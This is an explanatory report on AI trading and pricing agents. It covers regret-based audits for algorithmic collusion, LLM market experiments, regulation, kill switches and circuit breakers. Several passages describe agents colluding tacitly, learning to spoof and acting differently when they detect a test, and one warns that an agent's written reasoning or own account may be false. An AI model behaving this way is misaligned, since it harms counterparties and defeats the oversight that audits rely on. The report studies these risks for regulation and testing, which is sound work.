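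Even a careful deviation test misses high prices that do not rely on threats. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats, meaning threats worth carrying out, between their pretrained programs. Trading programs that wrongly avoid large orders do not punish anyone either. Both kinds of program can pass the test while the people who trade with them get worse prices.

### Auditing prices for regret

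Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that can catch this kind of restraint. It needs no access to the program's code and ignores whether anyone punishes anyone. It measures the seller's swap regret, or how much more the seller would have earned by consistently replacing one price with another:

Regret = max over σ of the average of [(σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)]

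Here p is the price charged in a round, c is the seller's cost and x(p) is the chance of a sale at that price. σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "charge 0.52 instead of 0.60". A seller that competes well should have an average regret close to zero after enough rounds.

In one of their examples, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that is the better deal, if either is worth its price. The last three columns follow from these assumptions.

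| Seller | Cost | Competitive price | Collusive price | Best price if the rival colludes | Regret per customer | Cost that would justify the collusive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.006 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.009 | 0.38 |

When seller 2 charges 0.66, seller 1 would earn more at 0.52 than at 0.60, and an auditor who knows seller 1's cost can detect this from its regret. But if the auditor knows only that the cost is between 0.05 and 0.30, seller 1 passes the audit, because 0.60 would be the right price for a firm with a cost of 0.26. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap because a regulator cannot know what human sellers are thinking either.

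Ordinary regret, which compares the seller's earnings with those from a single fixed price, would miss more. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. No single price would have earned more, so seller 1 has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and the audit detects this.

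The auditor also has to estimate sales at prices the seller did not charge, which requires some randomness in the seller's pricing. If a program charges 0.52 in a randomly chosen tenth of rounds, multiplying its sales in those rounds by ten gives an estimate of what 0.52 would have sold in all rounds. The original audit required programs to try every price occasionally. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tries.

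In tests, Q-learning sellers that had settled above the competitive price failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow, accurate range for their costs, but passed when the range was far too wide. The verdict also applies only to the run that produced the data, so a program that passes this month could collude next month against a different rival.

In an advertising auction, the bidder's value for the slot takes the place of the seller's cost. Bidders who collude on low bids could pass the audit by appearing to value the slot less than they do. Financial trading is harder to audit this way, because the profit from a different order depends on how far that order would have moved the price.

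An LLM agent's written reasoning is not enough to show that it is competing. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) caution in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that this text may not reflect what drives the agent's decisions.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Three comparisons with human data suggest that language models can stand in for people in a test market, but only for some questions. A firm may want to use them because experiments with people are slow and expensive.

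*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared markets of six language models with 19 human markets. Traders could buy a share with a constant fundamental value of 14 or keep cash that earned interest. People created large bubbles, and their average price was typically about 21 away from fundamental value. The gap was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the least accurate model. Individual models differed less from one another in final wealth than people did. When the researchers mixed all six models, one of three markets formed a noticeable bubble, though a smaller one than people typically produce.

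Struski and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they replicated Vernon Smith's 1962 double auctions with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own value or cost, and the equilibrium price was $2. In Smith's human market, the typical gap between trading prices and equilibrium had shrunk to 3.5% by the fifth round. The gap was 12% with GPT-5.4 mini, 16% with GPT-5.4 and 28% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

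GPT-5.4 traders captured only 36% to 67% of the possible surplus, depending on the round. They kept improving their quotes one cent at a time, and rounds often ended before they had agreed to trade, so more time might have helped. Still, such a poor result from a capable model is striking, because Gode and Sunder's random bidders came close to human efficiency. The smallest of the three models behaved most like people.

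A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average price in these markets was $2.33 in the first round and still $2.13 in the fifth. Struski and colleagues warn that LLM traders may miss the competitive price even when they are not colluding, so a tester needs to know how the same model behaves without collusion.

The models probably did better than people in Henning's market because they could calculate the fundamental value from the instructions. No trader in Smith's market knows enough to calculate the equilibrium price, so traders have to discover it by making offers and concessions. People seem to be better at that than the models.

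In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the auction formats that people find difficult are also difficult for language models. They measured the average gap between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. They reconstructed the human figures from published summaries of earlier experiments.

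| Bidders | Gap in first-price auctions | Gap in second-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

Three of the five models did much worse in first-price auctions, as people do, and broadly matched the human ranking of difficulty across other formats. But the models' errors often went in the opposite direction from people's. In second-price auctions, about 92% of people's errors were bids above the item's value, while 81% of GPT-4o's were below it. A seller who used GPT-4o to predict revenue could therefore be wrong about whether people tend to bid too high or too low.

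GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models designed to reason at length, made almost no errors in these auctions, so there was little to compare with people's errors. Newer models may be poor substitutes for people for the same reason. Shah and colleagues recommend checking that language models reproduce known human rankings, using them to narrow down a list of designs, and then testing the best designs on people. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study. Experiments with these models cannot measure how much people would lose when trading with an agent, which is the main question for an agent that will trade with the public.

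### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein worries little about whether AI agents' behaviour in an experiment carries over to real life (external validity), because the agents "do not know the difference".

A Q-learning program's table has no entry for whether the market is real, so the program cannot recognise a test. The test can still mislead a tester, because everything in the table comes from the market where the program learned. A program trained among trend followers who keep trading the same way however much they lose will learn to exploit them, and a program trained on replayed prices will learn to act as if its own trades have no lasting effect.

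Results also depend on settings that nobody can observe in real firms. In the noisy market that Goldstein's group simulated, changing the learning rate alone moved profits from near the competitive level to near a cartel's. In Luo and colleagues' games, a difference in costs alone broke up collusion. Such simulations can show that collusion is possible and explain how it arises, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is.

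Goldstein's argument is weakest for LLM agents, which can notice clues that they are being tested. Henning and colleagues began their prompt by telling the model that it was a subject in "a trading experiment". This may have encouraged textbook answers, but they did not test this possibility. Hartline, Long and Zhang raise a similar concern about testing pricing programs on simulated inputs, citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions when they detected a test.

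A firm can check whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by running the same market twice, telling the agent once that it is an experiment and once that it is trading for a client's account. If the agent trades differently, the firm should not trust the test. If it trades the same way, the firm has learned less, because the agent may have recognised both runs as tests.

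Test results for LLMs also go out of date. Luo and colleagues could not repeat an earlier study of collusion because its models were no longer available. When they gave newer models similar prompts, the models usually competed. A firm should therefore repeat its tests when its supplier updates the model.

### A trial with people

Suppose a firm has built an agent that trades on early information, and wants to know how it would affect the public. The following trial, in which all the numbers are invented, would test this.

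The firm recruits 720 people similar to those who will use the agent or trade against it, and divides them at random into 60 markets of 12. In each market, four people receive early news about an asset's value. These four let agents trade with their money in 30 hybrid markets and trade by hand in 30 control markets. The firm tells everyone that programs may be present in some markets, because that expectation can change how people trade.

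Each hybrid market has a control market with the same news, dividends and starting holdings. The control is needed because informed traders profit from others even when no agent is involved. Two of the four agents in each hybrid market are copies of the firm's agent, and two come from other developers and have never trained with it. All four keep the memory, instructions and ability to learn that they would have in real use, and their prompts don't mention an experiment.

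Trading proceeds normally on the first day. On the second day, the researchers run the deviation test in 15 randomly chosen hybrid markets. They double one agent's orders for one period, then compare the other agents' orders over the next five periods with those in the 15 undisturbed hybrid markets. They repeat the test with deviations of several sizes in copies of the market where simple programs replace the people. Unlike markets with people, these copies can use identical random draws.

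In a stress episode on the third day, a program that has no news sells a block of shares in each of the 60 markets, equal to a fifth of the shares in that market, within two minutes. The researchers record how far the price falls, how long it takes to recover, who cancels their bids and who keeps buying. This would show whether agents withdraw when people most need to sell, and whether other people buy in their place.

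The researchers report gains and losses separately for people who trade by hand and people who use agents. The results for the first day might look like this:

| | Control market | Hybrid market | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight uninformed people, trading by hand | $18.50 each | $17.00 each | −$1.50 each |
| Four informed people, after any fees | $23.00 each | $24.00 each | +$1.00 each |
| Agents' developers | – | $2.00 per user | +$2.00 per user |
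| Whole market | $240 | $240 | $0 |

The agents' users are slightly better off, but the people trading against them have lost 8% of their earnings. A report on the whole market would not show this harm, because the total has not changed. The researchers should also publish the same breakdown for the stress episode and the losses of the worst-hit tenth of people, which an average could hide.

People in the same market affect one another, so the trial has 60 independent observations, not 720. If the hand traders' average earnings typically vary by $2 from market to market, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about $1, so a loss of $1.50 would be too large to put down to chance. Even if the two groups' averages were equal, people could still be losing up to about $1 each.

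## Which rules and design choices limit the harm?

Existing rules limit some of the harm from learning agents, mainly by making trading firms test their software and cap the orders it sends. The rules do the least about programs that learn to hold back from competing, because competition law in the United States and the European Union depends on some kind of agreement or contact between firms. Better learning algorithms and market designs could help, but the evidence for them comes from markets much simpler than real ones.

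### Agreement and intent

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms do not break it merely by keeping prices high because they expect rivals to do the same, and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that such tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair competition without proving an agreement, but in 1984 an appeals court rejected the commission's case against makers of a petrol additive who had independently adopted similar pricing practices.

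In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. A concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. A firm is allowed to watch its competitors and adapt to what they do.

If Finn and Gita agreed by phone to buy 3 shares each instead of 4, both laws would prohibit their agreement. But if their programs arrived at the same orders by trial and error, there would be no agreement or contact.

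Manipulation law has a similar problem with intent. US law bans spoofing in futures markets, which it defines as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. In the first criminal trial under the ban, in 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia after the programmer who had built his software testified that the large orders were meant as decoys. The agent in Byrd's simulations learned to spoof when its only instruction was to maximise profit, so prosecutors would have no such witness.

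The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent, so the gap in EU law is narrower for manipulation than for collusion. The regulation covers orders that give or are likely to give a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore act against a learned spoofing pattern without proving that anyone meant to mislead, although the criminal offence still requires intent.

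### Do firms already answer for their algorithms?

A common view is that the law leaves no gap in liability, because firms are responsible for what their software does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's direction, so a firm cannot escape liability by saying that the algorithm chose the price.

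Treating the program as an employee settles who is responsible for its conduct, but not whether that conduct was illegal. An employee who noticed a rival competing less aggressively, and quietly did the same, would not have broken competition law, and neither would their employer. By the same reasoning, a firm whose program did this would not have broken the law either.

It is easier to argue that a firm is liable for its agent's manipulation once people at the firm know what the agent is doing. If a firm's monitoring shows that its agent's orders resemble spoofing and the firm leaves it running, a prosecutor can argue that the firm acted deliberately from then on, or at least recklessly. US futures rules also cover reckless manipulation. A firm can also break its duties to test and supervise its software without intending any harm.

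Recent changes in US law deal mostly with software that competitors share. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not restrained trade by separately licensing the same pricing software. A California law in force since January 2026 makes it easier to sue firms that share an algorithm fed with competitors' data, but a plaintiff still has to show that the firms agreed or that one coerced another. Neither would apply to two trading firms whose separately built agents had learned to compete less aggressively.

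### Testing, limits and kill functions

Since 2018, EU firms that trade by algorithm have had to test an algorithm before deploying it and before any substantial update. The tests must show that it will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. These requirements work well for finding software that crashes or gets stuck in a loop.

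Rules that apply when a trading program is substantially updated fit poorly with an agent that keeps learning. A Q-learning program revises one cell of its table after every trade, and no single revision looks like a substantial update. An LLM agent can change its behaviour even if the model stays the same, because it reads a longer record of past trades. In Luo and colleagues' pricing games, agents with such records came close to full collusion, while an agent without one usually competed.

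A firm can avoid this problem by freezing the agent and the record it reads between tests, and by testing each new version before release. This gives up some ability to adapt, and the agent keeps whatever it has already learned. For example, the collusive program in the experiments by Werner and by Normann and colleagues was frozen.

Firms must also block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. US brokers have had similar duties since 2011. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let $189 billion through to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest.

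Limits of this kind do little to prevent collusion or herding. Colluding traders place smaller orders than competing ones, so a maximum order size can't stop them. If 100 funds each sell an amount well within their own limits, the total may still be more than the market can absorb.

EU rules require a kill function, which cancels all of an algorithm's waiting orders at once. The collapse of the US broker Knight Capital in 2012 shows why one is useful. A faulty program sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong, and the firm lost some $460 million.

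But someone has to see a reason to use the kill function, and the owner of an agent that earns steady profits by colluding has none. Cancelling orders also leaves existing positions in place. Suppose an agent has just bought 1,000 shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall in the price. If the firm stops the agent before it sells them and the price drops by $2, the firm loses $2,000 on a position meant to carry almost no risk.

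### Circuit breakers

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own price bands, which can trigger a five-minute pause. The fall in May 2010 would have triggered the 7% halt under today's rules, but it did not reach the 10% threshold that applied then.

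EU exchanges set their own thresholds for each instrument. Amendments that member states had to apply by September 2025 also require exchanges to be able to halt trading in an emergency and to publish information about how they decide on halts.

Circuit breakers respond to the price, so they work the same way whether people, fixed programs or learning agents cause a crash. This makes them the best of the existing controls against many agents acting alike. They do nothing about slow harm, such as spreads that stay slightly too wide for years. The US market-wide halts also apply only to falls, so they don't stop bubbles.

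Regulators might prefer to stop only the agents at fault, but would have trouble finding them. EU exchanges must be able to tell which orders come from algorithms and tell those algorithms apart. The labels used for this don't show whether an algorithm learns or which language model it uses, so a regulator could not use them to find agents built on the same model.

### The Bank of England's position

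The Bank of England has paid more attention to this problem than most regulators, and its concern has grown quickly. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, set out two ways in which firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. The committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, devoted the April 2025 issue of the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* to AI.

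In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he named herding and closer links between key sectors, such as trading in UK government bonds, as possible risks. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

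The parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). She wrote that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding, and was working with foreign counterparts on how AI agents might affect trading.

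She went further in her June speech, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. She also doubted that people could approve every action. Simple arithmetic supports her doubt. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 234,000 in a US trading day, and a person who needs ten seconds to check each one could review only 1% of them in that time.

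A firm can make a named person accountable for an agent without having that person approve each trade. Breeden called for people to be responsible for the models, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong newspaper report on her speech. She compared AI models to teenagers who deny what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If the comparison is right, the people in charge need records that the agent cannot edit, because its own account may be false.

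The same report describes joint research by the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, into whether AI agents herd and what officials could do about it. One option being studied, though not proposed as a rule, is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would restrict or stop trading across the market if malfunctioning models caused a crash.

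In October 2026, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A survey that month by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority gave some idea of how much autonomy firms allow AI, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results.

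| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covered financial services in general, so these figures do not show how many agents trade, but they suggest that regulators have some time before broad autonomy becomes common.

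On 12 November, Jakubowski (2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Simulations offer some support for the concerns about collusion and volatility, but the threat to liquidity has been studied much less.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee met a week later. According to its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". The committee judged that advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also noted that firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers, citing outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft that had affected many firms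 at once.

This is a clear change from October 2025, but the committee's headline policy actions mainly concern bank capital and include no new rule for trading agents. Its advice on operational risks concentrates on cyber resilience and on overseeing suppliers that many firms rely on. The market episodes the committee describes also had more familiar causes. Hedge funds that sold to reduce their borrowing amplified a fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections. Leveraged funds that rebalance mechanically can also amplify falls, as recent volatility in South Korea showed.

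Business Quarter also reports that the committee thinks AI agents have had only limited use in systemically important functions so far, and that it wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority. The Bank is also running Project Logos with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, which uses simulated markets where AI agents act as portfolio managers. The project could show whether a broad kill switch would help in a crash or make it worse.

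### How a halt can make a crash worse

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on the first trading day of the year. It hit them again three days later, ending trading after about half an hour, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which selling speeds up as the index nears a threshold. A learning agent that can track how far the index is from a threshold might discover that selling before a halt is profitable.

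Halts in some assets can also make others harder to trade. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. A market maker in a fund normally protects itself by trading the shares the fund owns. Because many of those shares' prices were missing or unreliable, some market makers stopped quoting, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

Kill switches can also make a price fall worse if they stop the agents that supply liquidity. Suppose ten agents make markets, and each sale of 4,000 shares lowers the price by $20 divided by the number of agents still quoting. The first sale lowers the price by $2, and loss limits then switch off three agents. The second lowers it by about $2.86, and four more agents switch off. A third sale would lower it by about $6.67.

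| Sale | Agents still quoting | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 shares | 10 | $2.00 |
| Second 4,000 shares | 7 | $2.86 |
| Third 4,000 shares | 3 | $6.67 |

The price falls by $11.53 in total, compared with $6 if all ten firms had kept quoting. Each firm's kill switch protected its owner as intended. A switch that stopped every AI agent together could have the same effect in a single step, unless people were ready to buy in their place.

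Stopping the agents in stages would reduce this danger. An exchange could first limit how fast they send orders, then accept only orders that reduce their existing positions, and cancel all their orders only as a last resort. Pausing the whole market is cruder but treats buyers and sellers alike. US exchanges did this four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, though nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

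### Learners that cannot collude

Firms could also choose learning algorithms that do not settle on collusion. Nisan and Zerah define a large class of them, which they call domination-avoiding. A seller's price is δ-dominated if some other price would have earned more in all but a share δ of the rounds so far. For example, if $1.70 would have earned more than $1.90 in 995 of 1,000 rounds, then $1.90 is dominated at δ = 0.005.

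A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any small ε, there is some δ above zero for which it chooses δ-dominated actions in at most a share ε of rounds in the long run, whatever its rivals do. The condition is mild because the learner only has to abandon actions that have almost always been worse than some alternative.

The table shows why this prevents collusion. It uses the demand formula and settings from Nisan and Zerah's simulations, with a cost of $1 per unit and a choice of only three prices. Each figure is the seller's profit per 1,000 customers.

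| Seller's price | Rival charges $1.50 | Rival charges $1.70 | Rival charges $1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $234 | $316 | $374 |
| $1.70 | $198 | $304 | $400 |
| $1.90 | $136 | $231 | $337 |

If both sellers charge $1.90, each earns 44% more than if both charge $1.50. But $1.70 earns more than $1.90 whatever the rival charges, so both learners gradually abandon $1.90. Since $1.70 earns more than $1.50 only when the rival charges $1.90, both learners then end up at $1.50.

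Nisan and Zerah prove that domination-avoiding learners go through this kind of elimination in any finite game, with any number of players. In the standard pricing game with two identical sellers, nearly all prices end up within two price steps of the competitive level.

Low regret alone does not guarantee prices near the competitive level. Take two sellers with no costs whose customers always buy from one or the other, in a market where the competitive price is $2. Suppose both charge $10 in 100 of every 101 rounds and $1,000 in the remaining one, always raising the price in the same round. Each earns an average of $9.90 per customer. If one seller switched to a fixed price, the best choice would be about $993, which would win almost every customer in the $1,000 rounds and almost none in the others, for an average of $9.82. Neither seller therefore has any regret, although the price is always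 at least five times the competitive level. Nisan and Zerah prove that such arrangements exist for any price above the competitive one.

A price of $8 would have earned each seller more than a price of $10 in 100 of every 101 rounds, and a domination-avoiding learner acts on this kind of evidence. Learners with low swap regret are also domination-avoiding, because they would detect the gain from replacing $10 with $8. So are versions of multiplicative weights that learn more slowly over time, which are not mean-based.

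A learner that remembers recent prices is still domination-avoiding if it runs a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each recent price it might see. Q-learning programs can collude because they also look ahead to future profit.

An agent that never accepts a loss now for a larger gain later would be unlikely to drive up a price in order to sell to trend followers. But a firm using one would give up a good deal, because the agent would also struggle with legitimate tasks, such as spreading a large order over a day or paying a little to get rid of unwanted shares. Firms that profit from collusion also have no reason to switch to such agents unless a regulator makes them.

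The theorem sets no limit on how long prices take to become competitive, and it assumes that every seller uses such a learner. A rival that plans ahead might still exploit the learner. Learners with low swap regret seem the best choice, since they also limit what a rival can gain by manipulating them.

Noise is a more serious obstacle in financial markets. Without noise, Finn and Gita's programs would compete. If they could choose order sizes in steps of a tenth of a share, only orders between 3.9 and 4.1 shares would survive the elimination. But when noise traders buy or sell 10 shares at random, an order of 4.5 shares beats an order of 3 in half the rounds and loses in the other half. Neither order dominates, so the condition does not stop a program from wrongly avoiding large orders.

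A mean-based learner would eventually learn that the larger order earns more on average, but only if it had good estimates of what each order would have earned. In trading, those estimates depend on how far each order would have moved the price.

### Changing when agents trade and what they see

Batch auctions would remove most of the advantage of speed. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and trade them all at one price. In the earlier example, a fast program bought at 50 from a person just after news had raised the asset's value to 80. In a batch auction, two such programs would have to outbid each other, and the person might receive close to 80.

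A 2020 laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas found less predatory trading and lower transaction costs with batch auctions than with continuous trading. But exchanges have shown limited interest in batch auctions, and the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from them to continuous trading the same year.

Batch auctions are unlikely to stop collusion. Kyle's model is a kind of batch auction because it sets a single price for all the orders in a period, and Dou and colleagues' programs learned to collude in a market based on it. A single clear price in each round might even make it easier to detect that a rival has stopped colluding.

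Limiting what agents can observe helps prevent some forms of collusion. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from their programs' tables, collusion in the quiet market disappeared. But an exchange would struggle to hide prices only from programs, because firms would collect them elsewhere. Hiding prices from everyone would hurt people who rely on them.

Private data is easier to restrict than public prices. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under it, RealPage could train its models on landlords' private data only if the data was at least 12 months old. A similar limit could work for a supplier that sells trading agents to several firms and sees all their orders, but not for agents that learn from public prices.

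Exchanges can also make spoofing less profitable by charging for cancelled orders. In the earlier example, a spoofing sequence earns an agent 12 and an honest one earns 8. If the exchange charged 5 for the cancelled orders, spoofing would earn 7 and the agent would learn to avoid it. However, honest market makers cancel orders constantly as prices change, so the charge would push them to widen their spreads.

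An exchange can also hide part of the order book. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman simulated this in 2018 by concealing the price levels closest to the best bid and offer. A spoofer then has to place orders nearer to the market to be seen, and is more likely to trade by accident. But hiding too many levels would deprive honest traders of useful information.

### Advertisers have less protection than investors

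Advertisers who rely on autobidders have few of the protections that investors have, although far more of their market runs on learning agents.

| | Investors | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trading firms must test their algorithms | No comparable duty for autobidders |
| Price | Brokers must seek the best terms reasonably available | No general duty to seek the lowest price |
| Manipulation | Specific bans in securities and futures law | General law on fraud, contracts and competition |
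| Sudden losses | Order limits, kill functions and trading halts | Mainly the budget cap and pause button in the advertiser's account |

Better information would help advertisers notice when they pay too much. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to tell advertisers, on request, what they paid for each advertisement and what the website received. In the US case about Google's search business, a Google executive testified in 2023 that the company had raised ad prices by as much as 5%, and perhaps 10% for some searches, without telling advertisers. In September 2025, the judge ordered Google to disclose material changes to its search ad auctions.

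A platform that both runs the auction and supplies the bidder has a conflict of interest, which disclosure does not remove. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 would have required large advertising brokers to act in their customers' best interests, much as stockbrokers must. Platforms could also use the randomised auctions that help losing programs learn, or let outsiders audit their bidding programs for regret, but no general rule requires them to do either.

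Investors' protections have weak points too. To show that it sought the best terms, a broker compares a trade with other prices available at the time. If collusion has worsened every price in the market, the trade will still look good. In June 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour.

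Liability is especially uncertain when people let a third party's agent invest for them. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's committee found open questions about who is liable and who pays compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong. Some financial institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This protects customers from faulty agents but can keep them from using a better agent than their bank's.
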